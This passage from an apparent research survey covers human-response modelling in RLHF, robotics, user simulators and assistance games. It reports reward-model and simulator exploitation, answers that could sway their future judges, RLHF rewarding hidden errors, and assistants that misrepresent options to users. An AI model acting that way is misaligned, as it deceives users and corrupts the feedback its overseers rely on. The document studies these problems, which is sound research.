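*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* applies the idea to people who steer a robot arm with hand gestures. The researchers recorded 12 people learning to steer without help and fitted a neural network to predict how their understanding of the arm changes. They then tested the resulting robot teacher on 10 others, using software to make the arm lag in one direction. Each participant had three runs of about a minute with the teacher and three without. The teacher blended its commands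 equally with the person's, and early on it exaggerated the lag so people would notice it sooner.

With the teacher, people gave commands closer to the ideal ones (p = 0.001), but they did not feel they had performed better or understood the arm better. The robot blended its own commands with theirs throughout, so the result does not show how well people would have steered once the teaching stopped.

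### Two-level RLHF

RLHF contains a similar loop, but the follower is usually software. When developers repeat RLHF in rounds, they retrain the reward model on comparisons of the language model's latest answers, so each model's training depends on the other. Either model can be the leader in a two-level, or bilevel, optimisation.

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) treats the reward model as the leader and the policy as the follower. For each reward model, the policy that scores highest on it produces the clips of behaviour that people compare. Earlier methods fitted the reward model as if the clips came from a fixed source. PARL adds a term for how the policy, and therefore the clips, would change with the reward model. It computes this term by implicit differentiation, which requires second derivatives of the policy's objective and a single best policy for each reward model.

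On simulated robot tasks such as walking and opening a door, PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods. The teachers were also simulated, and compared clips according to the true reward, with some errors and short-sightedness built in. They always used the same rule to judge a pair of clips. The policy in PARL therefore affects what people see but not how they judge it.

Taken literally, PARL's objective scores the reward model on how well it predicts comparisons that the reward model helped bring about, a weakness it shares with the newspaper's forecast of a bank run. The objective therefore gives some credit for policies whose clips are easy to tell apart.

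Later work has mostly made the calculation less computationally demanding or more general. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) avoids the second derivatives by adding a bonus for randomness to the policy's objective, which makes a Boltzmann policy optimal. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) adds constraints, such as a limit on safety costs. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses a different problem, despite its name, because its leader and follower are both policies. One answers a question and the other tries to improve on the answer.

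Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, let the policy lead and the reward model follow. Their gradient has the same two parts as dJ/dπ, except that the second covers the policy's effect on the next reward model. Suppose that the reward model overrates a certain kind of answer. Producing such answers scores well now, but people then mark them down, and the retrained reward model scores them lower. For a reward model trained on squared error, a simplified version of the correction is

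−(r − U)·‖∇r‖²,

where r is the answer's score, U is its true value, and ‖∇r‖² measures how far training on the answer would move its score. The correction therefore penalises overrated answers and favours underrated ones.

Standard RLHF leaves this term out. The policy can then exploit the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting data can reinforce them. Gauthier and colleagues call this "alignment collapse". In their small simulations, it was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

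They also tested the correction on a language model with a billion parameters, using a second language model in place of human judges. A third model compared the answers to 817 questions. When the correction was calculated from the simulated judge's real preferences, the new method won 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A real developer wouldn't have those preferences for every candidate answer, so a second variant estimates the error from how the reward model's predictions changed between its last two versions. That variant had a small advantage, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties.

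The correction helps because the judge's preferences are a reliable standard. The full term rewards whatever raises the reward model's later scores. If an answer could persuade its judges to give similar answers higher scores in future, deserved or not, and the designer's model of the loop included this effect, the same calculation would count it as a benefit.

### The same mathematics for teaching and exploitation

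Nothing in the response term distinguishes good influence from bad. For example, a company that rents out the rehabilitation robot might lose customers as they recover, so that its reward is the original V minus 4h, where h is the patient's effort. The −4h term doesn't depend directly on the help, so the direct term is unchanged and repeated retraining still leads to 4/3.

The response term, however, changes sign. At 4/3 units of help it is now (8/3 − 4) × (−1/2) = 2/3, so the company gains by helping more. It does best by giving 1.6 units of help, twice the best amount under the original reward, and the patient's effort falls to 1.2. The patient and the response function are the same in both cases. Optimising through the patient's reaction makes the robot a better therapist under the original reward but encourages dependence under the new one. A machine that ignored the reaction would have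 treated the patient the same way under both rewards.

### When roboticists defend influence

Robots affect people whether or not their designers plan for it. Sadigh and colleagues argue that a car that only predicts other drivers and stays out of their way becomes defensive and hard to read. Human drivers, by contrast, edge into a lane to get others to make room. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* presents planned influence as a way to steer drivers towards safer outcomes. The thesis *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* finds that a robot can use its influence to collaborate more efficiently without giving up safety. It also extends the approach to language models, for example to steer a shopper to stay within a budget.

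The argument is more persuasive when the robot knows something that the person doesn't. Nikolaidis and colleagues, in an overview of several such systems, argue that a robot with better information should sometimes guide people instead of always following them. Their robots estimate how willing each person is to adapt, guide those who are willing and give way to the rest. In a test with an assistive arm, a robot that did this performed better than one that always followed the user, and users trusted the two about equally. A third robot, which always went for its own preferred goal, performed best by definition because performance was measured against that goal, but users trusted it less.

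The objection is that all of this depends on the robot having the right reward. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* assumes in its simulations that the robot knows best. In one, a simulated person wants to put an object in one of three trays but hasn't noticed that only one has room. The robot is rewarded for finishing the task with little intervention, and its reward includes no term for changing the person's mind. Even so, the robot pushes hard at the start until the person adopts its goal, because this saves effort later. If the robot's sensors were wrong, the same policy would steer the person away from a correct choice. The researchers also warn that if people have a bias missing from the human model, such as short-sightedness, the robot may influence them in unintended ways.

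People may not be able to correct such mistakes, because they may not notice the influence. The participants who steered the arm better with a robot teacher didn't report any improvement. This is weak evidence, since the study had only ten people and one-minute runs, but it gives designers a reason not to rely on users' impressions to detect harmful influence.

The table-clearing robot is the easiest case to defend. It has the same reward as the person, its information about its own motors is correct, and the person sees the failure and decides how to respond. A car that makes a stranger brake so that it can arrive sooner is much harder to defend. Its designer could include the other driver's lost time in V, but that driver would still have no say in how much it counts.

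## Learning how a person will respond from limited data

Optimising through a person's reaction requires a good estimate of the response function H, which designers rarely have. They must estimate H from records of people interacting with particular machines, and those records cover only the policies that somebody has tried.

### Models that confirm themselves

Suppose that retraining has settled at 4/3 units of help for the stroke patient, and that the designer has kept only the latest records, which show an effort of 4/3 every time. The models "effort is always 4/3" and "effort is 2 − a/2", where a is the amount of help, both fit these records perfectly. Under the constant model, the best amount of help is 4/3, which the machine already gives, while under the other it is 0.8. Another year of records at the same level of help wouldn't distinguish the models, because both predict the same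 effort there. A trial at one unit of help could, since the constant model predicts an effort of 4/3 and the other predicts 1.5.

Data gathered under the current policy, called on-policy data, are the best evidence of how people behave now, but they don't show how people would behave under a different policy. Records from earlier rounds of retraining can be useful because they cover several levels of help, but they are misleading if the patient was also recovering at the time. Varying the help at random avoids this problem because the changes in help then don't coincide with the recovery.

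Game theorists call the patient's situation a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player does what is best given their beliefs, which are correct about everything the player observes but may be wrong about what would follow from an action the player never takes. (A Nash equilibrium requires correct beliefs about the other players' whole strategies.) Every performatively stable policy πₛ fits this description if the machine's human model is "the person always follows H(πₛ)", because that model matches all the on-policy data and πₛ is the best policy if the model is true.

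In the example of the editor who checks drafts, a machine that has only ever left drafts rough has no evidence that steady polishing would lead to the cheaper arrangement. A short trial of polishing would seem to confirm that the editor always checks, because the editor decides from past experience and would check the first few polished drafts too, at a cost of 7 each instead of 4. A trial has to last until the person has adjusted to the new policy.

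### Human models in a cooking game

Even a crude human model can be better than none. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it, which earns both of them 20 points. A game lasts 400 steps. In one of the five kitchens the cooks easily collide, and in another neither can finish a soup alone.

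Some agents learned by self-play, practising with a copy of themselves, and others practised with a population of similar agents. A third group practised with a human model, a neural network that imitated recordings of people playing with each other. Carroll and colleagues had only about 16 recorded games for each kitchen, and they used part of them to build this model and the rest to build a separate "proxy human" for testing.

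The agents trained without human data scored very highly with partners like themselves, but with the proxy human they struggled to match an agent that imitated people. The agents trained on the human model did much better. In a study, 60 people each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained on the human model scored highest in three kitchens and was roughly level with the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against population training).

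The advantage was smaller with real people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the inflexible self-play agents, which the proxy could not do. In the cramped kitchen, for example, people learned which corner the agent always walked through and stayed out of it. The human model can't represent this learning. It was fitted to people playing with other people, and it follows the same policy whatever the agent does, so training on it amounts to maximising V(π, H(π₀)), where π₀ is another person's policy.

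Errors in the model also affect some methods more than others. A planner that searched for near-optimal moves against the human model got stuck in loops when paired with the proxy human, even though both models came from recordings of the same game.

Later work often replaced the single human model with varied simulated partners to prepare the agent for many kinds of people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent with partners that followed different conventions for sharing the work. In a test with 25 people in a ring-shaped kitchen, this agent was the only one of four to beat 3.25, the average score people achieved with an expert human partner. The result only just reached significance (p = 0.045).

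A varied set of training partners can still include no one like the person the agent ends up working with. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained with partners that used various strategies but all made onion soup, which scored best. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. The paper concludes that the set must include partners with preferences that the game doesn't reward. With this approach, a designer no longer needs one accurate human model but has to guess which kinds of people to include. And if each simulated partner follows a fixed policy, the set covers differences between people but not how one person changes in response to the agent.

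### Simulated users for language models

Chatbot developers face the same problem when they train an assistant on whole conversations, because reinforcement learning needs far more conversations than people can readily supply. Many therefore use a second language model, called a user simulator, to play the person. Its replies act as the MDP's transition rule, since they determine the assistant's next situation.

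The simplest simulator is an ordinary chatbot instructed to role-play a user with a certain goal. The main alternative is to train a model further on the user's side of real conversations, often from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond copying recorded replies by rewarding the simulator when a language-model judge cannot easily distinguish its reply from one the real user could have written.

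A simulator can also rate the assistant. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), the simulator writes a private assessment before each reply, including a score from 1 to 5 that can serve as the assistant's reward. Using this score more than halved the computation needed for training, because no separate judge was necessary. But users seldom say how satisfied they are. In the WildChat data, they criticised the assistant in about 14% of the turns and praised it in about 1%, so another language model had to infer the ratings that the simulator learned from. On 909 conversations that real people had rated, the simulators' average scores correlated at about 0.4 with the people's ratings. That was better than the 0.24 to 0.34 for role-playing models of the same sizes, but it is still a weak basis for a reward.

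Direct comparisons with people show that simulated users are usually too easy to deal with. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, asked 451 people to play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks, then had 31 simulators do the same tasks with the same agent. On a 0-to-100 index of likeness to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. GPT-4o, playing the customer, was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% for people. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once and to complain less. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

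*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. They were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an assistant tuned on them may serve those people worse without the designer noticing.

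To measure how the choice of simulator affects the finished assistant, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained several copies of a small assistant that differed only in the simulator they practised with. They asked 283 people to do a writing task with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with a role-playing simulator won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained original, so the training had no detectable benefit. The one trained with a simulator built from WildChat won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the role-play version. In tests scored by language models, using a larger model for the WildChat simulator significantly improved the assistant, but doing the same for the role-playing simulator did not.

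Naous and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from realism. Their assistant met 29% of the requirements on a set of user tasks before training, about 40% after training with a role-playing simulator and about 41% after training with one built from real conversations. A language model scored the assistant, so this is weaker evidence than the preferences of 283 people, but it suggests that the benefit varies with the set-up.

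Realism in one setting also doesn't carry over to another. Zhou and colleagues tested four small models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation, and all four scored below the best general chatbots, apparently because they had trouble following the detailed instructions for each customer's role. Better prompting isn't a simple remedy. A prompt based on what the researchers had learned about real customers brought the simulator closer to people on some features but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

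### How training exploits a simulator's errors

Training makes a simulator's errors more harmful than their average size suggests, because it searches for policies that score well, and some score well only because of errors. The more policies it searches, the more strongly it selects for these errors. If every candidate policy really earns −3.5 and the simulator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best of ten candidates will appear to earn about −3.04 and the best of a thousand about −2.53, although all are equally good.

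*LOGIGEN* (2026) shows this happening to a customer-service agent trained with a simulated user. The simulator ran at either a low or a high temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's wording is. At the low temperature, the agent's training reward rose faster and reached a higher level, but its score on retail tasks with a different simulated user peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. It had apparently learned to exploit the first simulator's predictable phrasing. The agent trained at the high temperature received less reward during training but eventually did better with the unfamiliar user.

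Suh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared an assistant trained on a role-playing user with one trained on the WildChat simulator. When tested with the role-playing user, they scored 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. When tested with a simulator that neither had been trained on, built from later conversations with other assistants, they scored 73.0 and 82.8. Testing only with the role-playing user would have missed this difference. Both experiments replaced one simulator with another, which can show that a policy is fragile but not that it works with people.

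A simulator built from real conversations reflects how people responded to the assistants in those conversations. The people in Suh and colleagues' training data were talking to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, so the simulator estimates H(π₀) for those assistants. As training changes the new assistant's policy, it produces conversations unlike any in the data. The simulator's replies in those conversations are guesses, and the assistant can learn to exploit their errors.

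One remedy is to start from the middle of a real conversation and simulate only the next turn or two, before errors can accumulate. But the assistant may then never learn habits whose benefits come later, such as asking a clarifying question. Another remedy is to train the simulator to withstand a policy that exploits its errors. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) does this by treating the policy as an adversary that searches for the errors that would most increase its reward. This helps most where existing data could correct the errors. For conversations unlike any on record, developers have to test the new assistant with people, record what they do and retrain the simulator.

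### Learning the response and the reward together

If new trials with people are unavoidable, it makes sense to choose the most informative ones. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, propose a way to do this for assistive robots such as exoskeletons. They divide the problem into two maps. The forward map, which corresponds to H, goes from the robot's policy to outcomes for the wearer, such as the energy they use to walk. The reward map, which corresponds to θ, goes from those outcomes to how much the wearer values them.

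In each round, the robot tries a new policy, measures the outcomes and asks the wearer whether they preferred it to the previous one. It uses the measurements to update the forward map and the wearer's answer to update the reward map through the Boltzmann rule for two options. The reward can be a curved function of the outcomes.

To pick the next policy, the algorithm predicts the outcomes and the wearer's answer for each candidate on a shortlist. It then updates both maps as if the trial had taken place, calculates how much uncertainty would remain about close choices between policies, and tries the candidate that should reduce this uncertainty most. A standard method scores candidates only by how much the answer would reveal about the reward, so it may request a comparison the robot can't reliably produce because the forward map is still poor.

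Park and Collins tested the method on 30 simulated users, each with eight outcomes that mattered. The algorithm had to learn their preferences well enough to predict 90% of choices between new pairs of outcomes, including some near-ties. Choosing policies at random took 958 comparisons, the standard method took 563 and the new one took 413. At two minutes per comparison, the new method was 18.2 hours faster than random choice but still took almost 14 hours. Without the near-ties, about 50 comparisons were enough, which is a more realistic number to ask of a patient.

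Keeping the two maps separate also means that if a new safety rule restricts what the robot may do, the designer can search the remaining policies using the maps already learned, without more trials. Across 210 such sets of restrictions, the new method's choices came closer to the best available policy than those of either alternative. With only a single black-box score for each policy, the designer wouldn't know why the wearer liked one, and would typically have to start again if the device changed.

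Leaving out some outcomes that mattered to the user sharply increased the method's errors, while adding irrelevant ones did only modest harm. Park and Collins therefore advise keeping any outcome that might plausibly matter.

The method has not yet been tested on people. The simulated users' responses changed with practice, and the algorithm followed the change by giving more weight to recent trials. But the change depended on how many trials a user had completed, not on which policies the robot had tried. A stroke patient who works less after a week of generous help would break this assumption. The simulated users' rewards were also fixed. It is harder to determine whether a person's choices can reveal their preferences at all when the robot has influenced those choices.

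### What it costs to find out

In the patient example, suppose that effort varies from session to session with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the designer knows precisely the average effort at the current help level of 4/3. The table shows how many sessions at a new level of help it takes for the two models' predictions to differ by two standard errors. The current reward is −3.56 per session.

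| Help in the trial | Reward if effort stays at 4/3 | Reward if effort is 2 − a/2 | Sessions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.78 | −3.25 | 36 |
| 0.8 | −4.12 | −3.20 | 15 |
| 0 | −7.11 | −4.00 | 3 |

A small change in help loses few points but takes many sessions to give an answer, while withdrawing help altogether gives an answer quickly but loses more. A designer who believes the constant model will also overestimate that loss, because the model predicts a loss of 3.56 points for each session without help, whereas the true loss is 0.44. Self-confirming models are therefore hard to dislodge, since they make the experiment that would refute them look more harmful than it is.

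Suppose the designer thinks each model equally likely. Three sessions without help lose 10.7 points if the constant model is true and 1.3 if it is false. If it is false, switching to the best level of help then gains 0.36 points per session. On average, the experiment produces a net gain only if the patient has at least 34 sessions left. The trial with one unit of help does better on average. Over 36 sessions, it loses 8 points if the constant model is true and gains 11 if it is false, so it gains an average of 1.5 points even before the designer acts on the result. These figures exclude the time the patient needs to settle at the new level, which would add sessions to every trial.

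The balance is different for a chatbot with millions of users, because a few hundred participants can reveal an error that would otherwise affect everyone, as they did for Suh and colleagues. Park and Collins, by contrast, have to learn each wearer's response separately. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. This check takes little effort considering how far simulated and real success rates differed in their own study.

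Some experiments are too dangerous to run at any scale. A designer can't put a car that never brakes on the road to find out whether drivers would give way to it. The car then has to rely on a model of drivers that nobody has tested under those conditions, so it is prudent to stay close to policies that drivers have already encountered.

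## Treating person and machine as a team with one aim

A designer who can't measure how people will respond to a machine can instead work out how they should respond. People who want a machine to learn their goals have a reason to act in ways that make those goals clear, and game theory can identify those ways. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed this idea into cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). It is the simplest kind of assistance game, in which a person and a machine earn the same reward but only the person knows what the reward is.

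### One reward, known to one player

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and of θ, using probabilities that both players know. Only the person sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, choose an action, see what the other did and earn the same reward. The robot's policy can depend only on past states and actions, so the robot has to learn about θ from what the person does. CIRL makes the person a player who can choose to teach the robot about θ, whereas an earlier model by Fern and colleagues treated the person as part of the robot's surroundings.

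A solution to an assistance game is a pair of policies, π for the robot and σ for the person, that together maximise V(π, σ; θ), averaged over the possible values of θ. A designer who optimises J(π) has to find out the person's policy H(π), whereas in an assistance game σ follows from the assumption that the person is a perfect teammate.

Sharing a reward can also make the response term disappear, because a small change in the person's behaviour has no effect on a score they are already maximising. Suppose the stroke patient shared the robot's reward, −(a + h − 4)² − a². They would supply an effort of h = 4 − a, each round of retraining would halve the robot's help, and the pair would approach the true optimum, where the patient does all the work.

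However, a common aim doesn't guarantee the best outcome when responses change abruptly. The editor who checks every rough draft already minimises the same total loss as the machine, but neither can reduce it by changing alone. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) proves that assistance games can have inferior solutions of this kind, where each policy is the best reply to the other but another pair of policies would do better.

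### Reducing two players to one

Games with private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player may have to track what the other believes, including what the other believes about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by imagining a coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. The person, who knows the true θ, takes the action listed for it.

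The coordinator faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a decision problem in which a decision-maker can't see the whole state and plans using probabilities for the hidden part. Here only θ is hidden, because it is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. So some optimal pair of policies depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

The reduction greatly increases the number of options, because the coordinator must choose among all the person's possible rules. In a kitchen where each player can prepare one of two ingredients or wait, there are 27 options per step if the person might want either of two recipes, and 2,187 with six. Hadfield-Menell describes an algorithm that avoids searching through these rules. Because the person knows everything relevant, it can calculate their best reply to each robot plan directly. With three recipes,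 this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four or more, the original method ran out of memory, while the new one took less than half a second.

### Why an expert demonstration can be a poor lesson

IRL normally assumes that people act as if no machine were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that acting this way is not generally the person's best policy. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

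Suppose θ is 0.49. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. The robot would conclude that θ is below one half and make 90 staples, for a total of 46.92. If the person instead made one of each, the robot would make 50 of each, for a total of 51. Giving up 0.02 points in the demonstration raises the total by about 4.1.

By the same calculation, the person should choose one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A person who ignored the robot would do so only if θ were exactly one half. Only people with nearly balanced preferences benefit in this example, so the average total over all values of θ rises just slightly, from 69 to 69.3.

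Teaching made more difference in a simulated navigation task. Expert demonstrators went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. Demonstrators who were teaching also visited other rewarding places. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot did significantly better after the teaching demonstrations, even though it used a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes the demonstrator is an expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to demonstrate this way. People's behaviour then depends on how they think the machine learns, as well as on what it does.

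### Teaching and interpreting at the same time

If people teach, a robot should interpret their actions as teaching. But that changes which actions teach best, which in turn changes how the robot should interpret them. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, look for a point where the two policies agree. They assume that the person chooses by the Boltzmann rule and can estimate the robot's current belief b from its behaviour:

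P(a | θ, b) ∝ exp(β·Q(a, b; θ)),

b′(θ) ∝ P(a | θ, b)·b(θ).

Q is the total reward the team can expect from now on if the person takes action a. It includes the benefit of moving the robot's belief from b to b′, so the person's choice depends on how the robot will interpret it. The second line is Bayes' rule, in which the robot's interpretation depends on how the person chooses. The algorithm starts at the last step of the task and works backwards, finding a choice rule and an interpretation that are consistent with each other at each step. Fisac and colleagues call the resulting robot pragmatic, by analogy with a listener who considers why a speaker chose certain words.

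In one example, a person wants soup but the robot believes that they want salad. The person waits for a turn. A literal robot, which interprets actions as if the person were ignoring its uncertainty, fails to work out the recipe. The pragmatic robot sees the same action, reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, and switches to soup.

With four possible recipes, simulated teams cooked the right one this often:

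| Person's β | Person ignores the robot's uncertainty, robot reads literally | Person teaches, robot is pragmatic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These simulated people behaved exactly as the robot assumed. Even then, the person's policy and the robot's may agree in more than one way. If the robot fetches a red object when the blue button is pressed and a blue object when the red one is pressed, a person who knows this will press blue to get red, and this works as well as matching the colours. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on matching colours, but their equations allow either convention.

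*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) extends this work and identifies why planning in such games is difficult. How the robot's belief changes depends on the person's entire policy, because an action is informative only when compared with what the person would have done under a different θ.

### Mistaking a literal person for a teacher

A pragmatic robot may be paired with someone who isn't teaching, and a literal robot with someone who is. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mismatch is worse. In their example, a robot watches a person choose between grass and pavement to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person picks each route half the time, whereas a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

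Suppose the robot starts out undecided and then sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third. A pragmatic robot lowers it to zero, which is a serious mistake if the person was literal and just happened to choose the pavement. Scoring the robot's beliefs with the quadratic rule, under which a certain and correct belief earns 1, gives these averages:

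| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Teaching person | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four combinations come in this order in every game with a shared payoff, apart from possible ties. A pragmatic robot is by definition the best reply to a teacher, so 1.00 is at least as high as 0.89. People teach to do better with a literal robot, so 0.89 is at least as high as 0.67. A literal robot is the best reply to a literal person, so 0.67 is at least as high as 0.50.

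The literal robot therefore always has the better worst case. The proof doesn't establish which robot does better on average, because that depends on what share of people teach. In the grass example, the pragmatic robot does better on average if more than 60% of people are teachers.

Data from people favour the literal robot more strongly than the proof does. Milli and Dragan used demonstrations Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people, who moved around a grid in which each colour of tile was either safe or lost them points. Some participants played only for their own score. Others knew that someone would learn from their demonstration, and earned a bonus based on the learner's score. As expected, a pragmatic robot with literal people inferred the rules less accurately than a literal robot with people who were trying to teach. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the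 pragmatic one when both learned from people who were trying to teach, although that difference could be due to chance.

Part of the explanation is that people differ. The teaching model was a better description than the literal model for only 70% of the people who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture of teaching and literal behaviour, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, but it was still more accurate than the literal robot, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways. Giving the pragmatic robot a mixed model that predicted people much better did not improve its inferences.

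Simulations by Hadfield-Menell suggest that the person's teaching matters more than the robot's assumptions about it. When the person taught, teams cooked the right recipe more than 90% of the time, averaged over robots trained with different human models. When the person did not teach, teams succeeded about 70% of the time if the person was rational and 40% if the person was error-prone. Milli and Dragan suggest building robots that are easier to teach, which might mean simpler ones. I think this is the most practical lesson from their results, because a literal robot benefits from good teaching but doesn't depend on it.

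### An assistance game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Most early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, and only the person can see the plan. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each mistake.

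Laidlaw and colleagues first fix a human model, which turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant alone. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm did badly at this. Most of its early block placements were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing, and even the best version in their main comparison built only 7% of the house. That version was rewarded only for blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this kind of reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

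AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict which blocks belong in the finished house and what the person will do next. It then chooses its actions by using these predictions to simulate the results of different options. The search procedure is adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. The assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated person's building actions from 200 to 158.

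The team compared eight human models, using 18 recorded building sessions by five people to fit those that needed data:

| Type of human model | How well it predicted people's actions | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward (2 models) | Poorly | 99–100% |
| Imitates recordings (3 models) | Well | 30–41% |
| Imitates recordings and plans ahead (3 models) | Almost as well | 66–75% |
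| Real people | – | 80% |

Human models based on imitation alone made small errors that accumulated, so they built too slowly. Models that combined imitation with planning generally produced the assistants that worked best with other human models. Assistants trained with pure reward-maximisers did worst, which is a reason to be cautious about theories that assume a rational or Boltzmann-rational person.

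Sixteen people worked with an assistance-game assistant that had been trained with a combined model. Each person built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an experienced human helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, the assistance-game assistant averaged 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human helper 4.0. People also needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone (p < 0.05). They were impressed that it learned from corrections, because when a person removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

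This is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, though the study was small and did not include an assistant trained with RLHF, which is hard to apply to single moves in a building game. The training also leaves out the part of the original theory in which people learn how to teach the assistant, because the human model's policy stays fixed while the assistant trains, as in the cooking game.

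Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a similar method for chatbots. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. Because the score would depend on the task and not on the user's approval, the assistant would gain less by fooling the user and more by asking good questions. Two later papers develop assistants that ask about a user's hidden intent:

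- *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has the assistant plan with a fixed, simulated user. To make the test more realistic, the users in the test environments come from a different simulator.
- *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) removes details from full descriptions of images and rewards the assistant for recovering them from simulated users, who may run out of patience. The evaluation then uses real people.

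### When a good teammate hides information

In CIRL, both players see everything except θ. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) let each player see only part of the situation. They ask whether an assistant that fully shares the person's goal would ever choose an action that gives the person less information than another action with the same practical effect.

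An assistant that shares the person's aim will often reveal its own errors. Suppose that an assistant installs some software, with a 50% chance of success, and can switch on a log that records the result. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without the log, the person should not run the experiment, and earns nothing. With the log, they run it only if the installation worked and earn half a point on average, so the best assistant switches on the log. RLHF can create the opposite incentive, because people may give higher ratings when they don't see an error message.

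Emmons and colleagues find three situations in which hiding information can be optimal. In one, the assistant knows something it can't tell the person. A person asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the rest of the system. It removes the incompatible versions from the list so the person picks one that works. If the person knows the assistant does this, the shorter list is more informative than the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids hiding information, once the person's knowledge of the assistant's policy is taken into account. The assistant also doesn't need to shorten the list if it can explain the problem and the person understands.

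An assistant can also hide information to find out what the person wants. For example, a person choosing between two computers cares a lot about having a graphics processor and only slightly about the brand of the main processor. Neither computer has a graphics processor, but the assistant makes it look as if one does. The person's choice then reveals the preference that will matter when the assistant has to choose for them later. The assistant has misrepresented the options, which is still interference even if the person knows its policy. If both sides can communicate freely, the assistant can ask instead.

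The remaining reason is that more detail can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a person must pick one of two settings for a command. One is worth nothing and the other is worth 1 or 7 points, with equal probability. A short summary identifies the better setting, and the full manual also gives its value. With the summary, the person compares an expected value of 4 with 0. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 earns an average of 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because they make more mistakes when they know the difference is only 1.

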